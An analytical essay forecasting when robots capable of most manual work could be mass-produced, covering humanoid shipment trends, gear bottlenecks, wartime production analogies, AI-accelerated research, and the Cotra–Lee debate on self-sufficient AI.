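Humanoid production has kept up its pace of growth in 2026. Nobody has an exact count, partly because the market is so new. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide estimates of 19,100 and over 22,000, the latter from the market researcher Counterpoint. A Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint puts the total for the first nine months at over 38,000. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, the year's total would be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure. That is a doubling time of just under seven months.

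Few buyers want humanoid robots to replace workers. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that more than 60% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 19% went to guiding and serving visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Eastmoney reports that parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

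Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2025) forecast a much faster move into industry, with logistics, manufacturing and the car industry taking 72% of new humanoids in 2027. For that to happen, the share going to manufacturing and warehouses would have to quadruple from its level in the first half of 2026. Sales to industry are a better sign of progress toward AGI than sales to theme parks, because factories need robots that do useful work rather than just wave and dance.

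### From 16,000 to 40 million a year

The distance from 2025 output to the 40 million robots a year in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate is:

40,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 2,500, or about 11.3 doublings

The date then depends on how long each doubling takes, counting from the middle of 2025:

| Doubling time | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.6 | Early 2031 |
| 9 months | 8.5 | Late 2033 |
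| 12 months | 11.3 | Late 2036 |

An error in the target matters less than an error in the growth rate. If robots work at a fifth of human speed, the target rises to 200 million a year, but reaching it takes only 2.3 more doublings. That adds 14 months at the fastest growth rate in the table and 28 months at the slowest.

The number of humanoid robots has recently doubled every six months, but Denain and Rivière consider this rate probably anomalous. A few more workshops are enough to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand, but going from 10 million to 20 million requires an entire industry. Demand from laboratories and parks is also limited, so unless humanoids can do useful work, orders would stop doubling long before output reached 40 million. Extending the trend gives about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a figure that Denain and Rivière call much more speculative than their projections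 for other robots.

A doubling time of 12 months matches what market researchers expect. IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, which is five doublings in five years. Fortune (2026) cites a forecast from the research firm Omdia that shipments could pass a million a year by the early 2030s. But these forecasts assume that the market develops gradually. A humanoid that could do most manual jobs for less than a worker's wage would attract far more orders, which would give manufacturers good reason to grow faster.

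### What happened when demand jumped before

Denain and Rivière looked for evidence in past demand shocks, sudden jumps in demand that forced factories to expand. The growth figures below are theirs, and the doubling times follow from the growth during each shock.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during | Doubling time during |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
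| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 16 months |

Only American tank and synthetic rubber production doubled in six months or less. The rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with the government paying for it. In the cases judged most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

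To apply this to humanoids, they imagined that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They assumed that output would by then be about 200,000 a year and that its doubling time would have lengthened to nine months, equivalent to 2.5-fold growth a year. Multiplying that rate by 1.4 or 2.2 gives 3.5-fold or 5.5-fold growth a year. Over three years, output would grow about 44-fold to 170-fold, reaching roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

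Robot production might grow faster or slower than wartime production did. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth more than any product in the table, so companies could spend more on removing each bottleneck. But wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, a power companies lack. The calculation also multiplies an assumed starting rate by a ratio from very different industries, and small changes in either make a large difference over three years.

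### Factories and gears

The time it takes to build factories limits how soon robot output can rise above the existing trend. Tesla began trial production of cars in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground there. Denain and Rivière think that a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if money were not a constraint, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, though converting an old car factory can take six to 10 months.

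The amount of construction needed looks manageable. The estimate is based on RoboFab, the American factory of the robot maker Agility, which aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year in 70,000 square feet. If it achieves 60% of this, making 10 million robots a year worldwide would take about 110 million square feet, or some 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Making 40 million robots a year would take four times as many workers, still a small workforce by the standards of the car industry. The weak point of the estimate is RoboFab's target of 10,000, because the factory now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year.

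Parts are a tighter constraint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so each major joint needs a reducer, a set of precision gears that trades speed for force. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, of which a humanoid needs four. Current production of either type would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if no other industry used any.

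Several other parts would run short well before 40 million:

| Part | Humanoids a year that current supply could support | Increase needed for 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 80× |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1 million | 40× |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 32× |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 27× |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 9× |

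Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful. Reducers are easier to make than chips because they need accuracy to thousandths of a millimetre rather than millionths, and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output of reducers to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, even without a shock. With a shock, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible.

These numbers are for a fairly simple robot without very dexterous hands. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators in each hand. If the rest of the industry adopted similar designs, the number of reducers per robot could triple, and current reducer production would then support fewer than 170,000 humanoids a year. Warehouse robots can often use simple grippers, but much of the work included in a demanding definition of AGI, such as wiring a house, may need better hands.

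### Output after a shock at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière lowered their range for humanoid production after including these limits. Factories would be under construction for much of 2028, leaving only about two years of full-speed growth. They think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible if gear production expands aggressively. Making more than 15 million would take unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands.

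Even the plausible range is two or three doublings short of 40 million. If each doubling takes six to 12 months, output would reach 40 million between the end of 2031 and the end of 2033. The clearly achievable range is about four or five doublings short, which would move the date to between late 2032 and late 2035.

After reaching that yearly output, factories would need another one to two years to build the full workforce. If each robot works 20 hours a day and lasts 20,000 hours, factories making 40 million a year can maintain a workforce of about 110 million. With output doubling every six to 12 months, they would have made only about 30 to 60 million by the time they reached that rate. The total time from the first capable robots to a full workforce would then be about six to nine years.

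Other machines could take over some of the work sooner. For the same date, Denain and Rivière give a central estimate of 8 to 15 million four-legged robots a year and think 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable. Neither can do a plumber's job, but using a mix of machines would reduce the number of humanoids needed.

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and design the parts. They mostly leave out robots that help build more robots, and they do not model a superintelligent AI that directs the work. Either could shorten the delay, though robots would add little to the labour supply until there were many capable ones. A superintelligent AI could help sooner, for example by redesigning a joint to use fewer scarce gears, so the first year or two of the estimate is less certain than it looks.

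### How the delay enters a date

Manufacturing affects the date of AGI only if the definition requires many machines. In a hypothetical example, software able to do every desk job arrives in 2028. A robot passes a forecasting platform's test in 2029, and robots able to do most manual work arrive in 2030. Enough chips and power become available in 2032, and building enough capable robots takes seven years.

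| Target | Calculation | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Mental work only | Software | 2028 |
| Mental work and one robot task | Later of 2028 and 2029 | 2029 |
| Nearly all work, in wide use | Latest of 2028, 2032 and 2030 + 7 | 2037 |

The first target needs no extra manufacturing, because the developer that trained the software already has enough chips to run many copies. The second needs only one robot. Only the third includes the seven-year delay. If robot makers could cut that delay to less than two years, the date would depend on chips and power instead.

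A definition that requires human-level cost but not wide use falls between the second and third targets. Prices usually fall as production grows, so manufacturers would have to build some number of robots before they became affordable. Chinese companies already sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics does, while making tens of thousands a year. Humanoid robots may therefore become cheap enough well before production reaches 40 million a year.

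The seven years should also shrink if capable robots come later, because production could grow in the meantime. The six-to-nine-year estimate starts from a world that makes 200,000 humanoids a year. If output reached 510,000 in 2030, as IDC expects, and kept doubling each year, it would be about 16 million by 2035. After a breakthrough that year, output would need little more than one further doubling. A forecaster who moves the breakthrough from 2027 to 2035 should therefore move the date of wide use by less than eight years, unless production had stopped growing for lack of useful robots.

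## Whether robots must come before AGI, or follow from it

Researchers disagree about what has to happen before someone can build the first capable robot, which factories could then mass-produce. Some hold that intelligence needs a body, so robots have to come before the algorithms for AGI. Others expect the software to come first and then speed up work on chips and robots. Sceptics reply that the need for experiments, factories and practical know-how will keep physical work slow however good the software becomes.

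The order in which robots and AGI must arrive determines whether a forecaster adds up the stages' durations or takes the later of their dates. If robots must come first, every delay in robotics also delays AGI that does only mental work.

### The claim that intelligence needs a body

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for starting with bodies around 1990. He argued that a computer's symbols mean little until sensing and acting connect them to the world. He also pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that move and perceive well, but very little time after that to produce language and logic. On this view, physical skills are the hard part, reasoning depends on them, and a program that skips them will be brittle. In 2005, the cognitive scientists Linda Smith and Michael Gasser made a similar argument from how babies learn by handling things and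 moving around long before they can talk.

Models trained mostly on text have come much closer to expert reasoning than they should have if this were right. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that AI systems now produce original proofs on long-standing open problems and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. A month later, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. None of this required a body, so robots do not have to come first for mathematics or programming.

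The models learned from text and pictures made by billions of people who have bodies, so a defender of Brooks can argue that they rely on those people's physical experience. That may be true, but it doesn't support his forecast, because if other people's recorded experience is enough, nobody has to build a robot before building the software.

A narrower claim about touch has held up better. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee, the moderator, Clara Collier, summarised a newer argument by Brooks. He argues that human hands rely on a very rich sense of touch, and that robots lack the sensors to record these signals, so developers have no data from which a model could learn human dexterity. Collier also gave the usual reply, that robots can use different senses, much as self-driving cars make up for poorer vision with radar and lidar (which measures distance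 with lasers).

Robot tests provide some evidence for both sides. Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key by vision alone, and GPT-6 Astra outscored specialised robot models in simulation, but Astra was poor at precise movements. A model without a body can evidently work out what to do with a cup, but it is still unclear whether it can learn to handle one as deftly as a person without much practice by robots.

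Models are also weak at some mental work, such as long and messy projects. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, attributes the failures on long projects to poor learning on the job and inflexible long-term memory. A lack of bodily experience could also be the reason, but that explanation is less direct, and it isn't obvious that a model needs a body to learn on the job or to have a more flexible memory.

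### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra's January 2026 post proposes a milestone that includes every stage, which it calls a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. It would have to repair its buildings and keep the electricity on. To grow, it would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build somewhere to put them.

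In one respect, self-sufficient AI is harder to achieve than AGI under most definitions, because no person can remain anywhere in the supply chain. It is easier in other respects, because the machines don't have to work for as little as $25 an hour or provide services that only people need, such as haircuts. A forecaster therefore can't use a date for self-sufficient AI as a date for AI that does nearly all human work.

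Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036. A later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, sets out the order of events, with three thresholds for any sector of the economy:

- **Adequacy:** machines can make some progress with no people at all, however slowly.
- **Parity:** removing the machines would slow the sector more than removing the people.
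- **Supremacy:** removing the people would speed the sector up.

She applies these to AI research and then to AI production, which includes everything from mines to chip factories and power plants. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, though she wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already happened. Parity might take another couple of years and supremacy one more, so supremacy would arrive around 2031. The resulting systems would learn new skills, including robot control, from far less data than today's models need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

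Cotra's argument depends on quick deployment. She doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. The industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and AI companies could take over slow suppliers. She also expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the supply chain by then.

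A couple of years looks too short to replace even a tenth of the world's workers, since building enough robots would take roughly six to nine years. It is more plausible for self-sufficiency. Cotra pictures a population of AIs supported by millions of robots, and Denain and Rivière think factories could make that many within three years of a breakthrough.

She told Lee that her ten-year median assumes that companies automate physical and mental work in parallel, as many are now trying to do, while AI becomes much more intelligent overall. If robotics made no progress until AI research was fully automated, her date would presumably be later.

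### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The software-first view depends on AI accelerating AI research, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a condition for this acceleration to sustain itself. If doubling research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms while the number of chips stays fixed, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can then double the quality again.

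If a doubling of effort improves algorithms by 0.7 of a doubling, each further gain is smaller, at 0.49 of a doubling, then 0.34 and so on. The gains total 2.3 doublings, or about a fivefold improvement, before progress stops. If a doubling of effort instead improves algorithms by 1.2 doublings, each gain is larger than the last until something else runs short. Estimates from past research allow for a return below one doubling, but 80,000 Hours sees a good chance that it is higher.

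The fixed number of chips may itself limit progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI finds this argument suggestive but considers the evidence for it shaky, and it sees plausible ways for automated researchers to get around the shortage.

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed about 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents in a day.

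If agents instantly did 46% of all research and people spent their time on the remaining 54%, research would go at most 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). The actual gain could be smaller, because the 46% figure covers only tasks that people chose to hand over, and somebody still has to check the results. It could also be larger if cheap agents make it worth running experiments that nobody would have attempted before.

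Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, was more cautious. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the work. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. About seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

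Both statements could be accurate. AI can do a lot of useful work without changing the overall pace if another step, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. Releases can also become more frequent without progress speeding up. Still, the safety report is stronger evidence than a chief executive's interview because it measured what matters here.

By contrast, METR's estimates imply that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. One reason for caution is the gap between benchmarks and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The tasks implied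 by the trends were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's, and the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that scores on three of four measures rose two to three times faster after developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Developers made several other changes in the same months, including using much more reinforcement learning. Scores on the fourth measure did not accelerate, possibly because models get only five attempts to submit working code.

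The companies' evidence ranges from no significant speed-up to slightly less than double the pace. It all concerns software research, where experiments run on computers, and doesn't show that AI has sped up the development of chips or robots, apart from narrow tasks such as programming a robot dog. The loop also depends on companies choosing to run it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

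### From software to an industrial explosion

Binder gives the most detailed argument that robots would follow from software. He defines AGI as AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, and thinks current systems are not close to it. But he argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control.

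The weakest step in the software-first argument is the one from desk work to controlling robots. Software could do every desk job and still be far too slow to keep a walking robot upright. The best reply is that it could write a small, fast program to control the joints, or train a smaller model to do so, as engineers do now. This would take some time and probably some practice on real robots, so robots might not be ready as soon as the software is.

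Binder's evidence about bodies is stronger. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate with them. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks that have no sense of touch. If a machine can do a job with a person at the controls, its body is good enough and only the control is missing. This test reveals little about durability, though, since a robot wears out just as fast when an expert operates it.

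He also expects robots to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At a fifth of human speed, it would pay for itself in about seven months, not counting repairs and computing, and would still attract plenty of buyers.

Binder used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Today about four fifths of output goes to consumption, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because there would be no one to work in them. If factories could also make robot workers, nearly all their output could go into further growth, and the tables imply that output would then double about once a year. Allowing for construction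 time, it would double in under two years. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

The start would be slower because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two. Robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, which is faster than Denain and Rivière's estimates for humanoids alone.

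Davidson and MacAskill, researchers at Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, call this process an industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they divide it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines build more machines, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. They argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software, and discuss how output might eventually double every week.

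Robot factories could improve themselves more reliably than programs, because a factory can double its output by building a second factory of the same design. Binder's calculation assumes no new technology. An algorithm gets better only if somebody finds a new idea, and ideas may become harder to find.

The phase in which AI directs people matters most for the order of the stages, because it could begin before good robots exist. An AI could plan a factory, train the builders through an earpiece and diagnose faults from a worker's camera. That would speed up robot development even if robots did none of the work.

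Binder argues that even if one task in 20 could not be automated, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could help with the remaining one. This assumes that people can get to where the work is.

### Why physical work could stay slow

Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks they often could not. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of a job, that person has to be there. People also have to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. He accepts that an AI could in theory run a society of willing people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them cheaply. But he thinks it would need tens of millions of people, while Cotra thinks thousands might eventually be enough.

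His dates are much later than hers:

| Forecaster | Self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|
| Cotra | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
| Lee | Under 10% within 20 years, median of 50 years, 10% to 20% chance of never |

Lee bases this mainly on earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots bringing students their lunch and thought they would soon be everywhere. The robots needed no major breakthrough and the company has grown a great deal, but most places still don't have them. He suspects repairs, reliability and thin profits were to blame. Waymo's software handled 99% of situations about a decade ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

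Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots after the first one with all the physical abilities of a person. Ten years is close to the six to nine years implied by Denain and Rivière's estimates for a workforce of about 110 million. Most of Lee's 50 years must therefore pass before that first robot exists, so slow manufacturing explains only a small part of his disagreement with Cotra.

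The more important disagreement is over why today's humanoids aren't useful. Cotra thinks they mainly need better AI, as self-driving cars did. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind, in their hands and even more in their durability. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor makes no economic sense, however intelligent it is. The skill of remote-controlled robots supports Cotra's view, but it doesn't answer Lee's point about repairs, and there is little public data on how long humanoids last in heavy use.

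Endurance testing is also hard to speed up. Confirming that a robot lasts 20,000 hours, the lifetime Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed, takes over two years of running it day and night. Engineers can test many copies at once, or load the joints more heavily so they wear out sooner, but they can't be sure that the quicker tests reproduce every fault.

Lee's other argument is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the factories might take decades. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

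Lee doubts that replacing factory staff would raise chip output much. Collier points out that a shortage of trained people is a common complaint about building chip factories in America, so replacing staff could at least help to open new ones. Trial and error is a less convincing answer in chipmaking, because a wafer takes weeks or months to pass through the factory and a mistake may not show up until the end.

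Both sides are partly guessing, because few people have studied how hard the relevant technologies are to develop. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho find it quite plausible that automating AI research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts. They object that forecasters predict exotic machines within a year or two of such AI without estimating how hard those machines are to build. They don't argue that progress in physical technology will be slow.

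They suggest choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do and how many copies exist, and working out how long the job would take. They could think of only one public example, Binder's design for a solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could double within weeks. The method would also suit robots well. For example, it could be used to estimate how long a million expert AI engineers would need to develop a durable hand, and how much of that time would go on testing. The answer would help forecasters more than another general argument about bottlenecks.

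### Erdil and Besiroglu's later date for software

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, doubt that even the software will come soon. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they estimated when AI, not counting robots, would be able to do everything a remote worker can. Erdil said around 2045, and Besiroglu said about five years earlier.

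Besiroglu counted the major abilities AI had gained over the previous decade, such as game playing, language and abstract reasoning, and found about one every three years. Several more might be needed, including coherence over long periods, the ability to act independently, and a full understanding of images and sound. At the same pace, three more would take only nine years. But training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over that decade, or about three for each new ability. He thought the economy could afford only three or four more orders of magnitude, which might be enough for just one new ability.

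In another conversation that year, Erdil and Barnett, then both at Epoch AI, discussed why everyday abilities are so hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec had observed that adult reasoning is easy for computers but a toddler's skills are difficult. Erdil explained this by how much people differ in each skill. Computers needed about a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined to get from the level of a club chess player to that of a world champion, so evolution had clearly not perfected human chess. Nearly everybody can use a fork or assemble flat-pack furniture, which suggests that evolution has brought those skills close to their limit and that they will be hard for machines to match. Furniture assembly by robots is still at an early research stage.

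This argument partly resembles Brooks's, but it doesn't imply that software needs a body. If it is right, AI should become good at mathematics early and gain ordinary competence late, which is roughly what has happened.

Erdil's dates have held up less well. By 2025 he had already cut his estimate for remote work from 40 years to 30, and he admitted he had been too pessimistic about mathematics. He gave more weight to revenue, because it shows whether AI is doing work that people will pay for. OpenAI was then forecasting $100 billion a year in revenue by 2029, which he had come to find plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that figure by July 2026. Besiroglu had said that $100 billion would not change his mind much but $500 billion would.

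Besiroglu also rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion, comparing it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance at the same time. He and Erdil do expect explosive economic growth eventually. They think it will come from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy and will require many kinds of progress at once, whereas Cotra expects it to come from a burst of AI research that solves the remaining problems.

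### How much a speed-up would help

An invented example shows what is at stake. Software able to do all mental work is ready in 2030, and robots still need ten more years of development at today's pace. AI then speeds up some or all of that work:

years left = 10 × [share AI cannot speed up + (1 − that share) ÷ speed-up]

If AI makes all the work three times faster, the ten years of work take 3.3 years and capable robots arrive in 2033.3. If half the work cannot go any faster, that half still takes five years and the other half takes 1.7, so the robots arrive in 2036.7.

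| Share AI cannot speed up | No speed-up | 3× faster | 10× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 2033.3 | 2031 |
| Half | 2040 | 2036.7 | 2035.5 |
| 90% | 2040 | 2039.3 | 2039.1 |

Cotra's view is closest to the top row and Lee's to the bottom one. If AI cannot speed up half the work, even infinitely fast AI could not deliver robots before 2035. In that case, raising the speed-up on the other half from three to ten saves only 1.2 years, while reducing the fixed share from half to none saves 3.3 years at the threefold rate. A forecaster therefore learns more from finding out which steps AI cannot speed up than from finding out exactly how clever the AI will be. A threefold speed-up is also well above the 1.7-fold estimated for AI research at Anthropic.

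The example falls between the two simple rules for combining dates. Suppose the software slips from 2030 to 2035 while robot development continues at today's pace. Five years of robot work then remain, and if AI makes all of it three times as fast, robots arrive in 2036.7, which is 3.3 years later than if the software had been ready in 2030. The delay would be 1.7 years if AI could not speed up half of the remaining work, and zero if it could not speed up any of it. It would be the full five years if no robot work could start before the software was ready.

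The table covers only the time until capable robots exist. If AGI is defined to require their wide use, a forecast also has to include the years it takes to manufacture them. AI could shorten those years too, but only where the delay comes from something other than construction or the supply of parts.

### Observations that would separate the views

Developers could test the need for a body by training two otherwise identical models, one with a large amount of robot experience and one without. If the robot-trained model were much better at long office projects, that would support Brooks's argument about mental work. For physical work, they could compare robot hands with and without rich touch sensors. If only the hands with these sensors kept improving at delicate jobs as the data grew, robots would need better sensors as well as better software.

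The claim that software will shorten the later stages needs evidence from outside software. The best evidence would be a robot or chip maker whose new designs reach customers much sooner once AI does most of the engineering. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If that happens and robot hands are still improving at the old rate two or three years later, the share of work that AI cannot speed up is probably large.

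Lee would change his mind if humanoids quickly became numerous, cheap and easy to repair. This would hold even if their hands were still poor, since people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced rapidly but companies bought few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still filling the gaps between specialised machines. Cotra would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She also wants to see a graph of how good robot hands are getting, and to know whether $100 million would be enough to build a great one.

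Cotra proposes settling their disagreement by counting the people needed to keep AI systems running. Counting humanoids alone would not be enough, because specialised machines could take over much of the work in mines, power plants and chip factories. She guesses that today's systems need tens of millions of people, and would like somebody to map every job involved and track the total. Lee would be wrong about the jobs at the edges if the total fell to a few thousand, but right if machines took over 95% of each job and the total barely moved because every site still needed somebody on hand.
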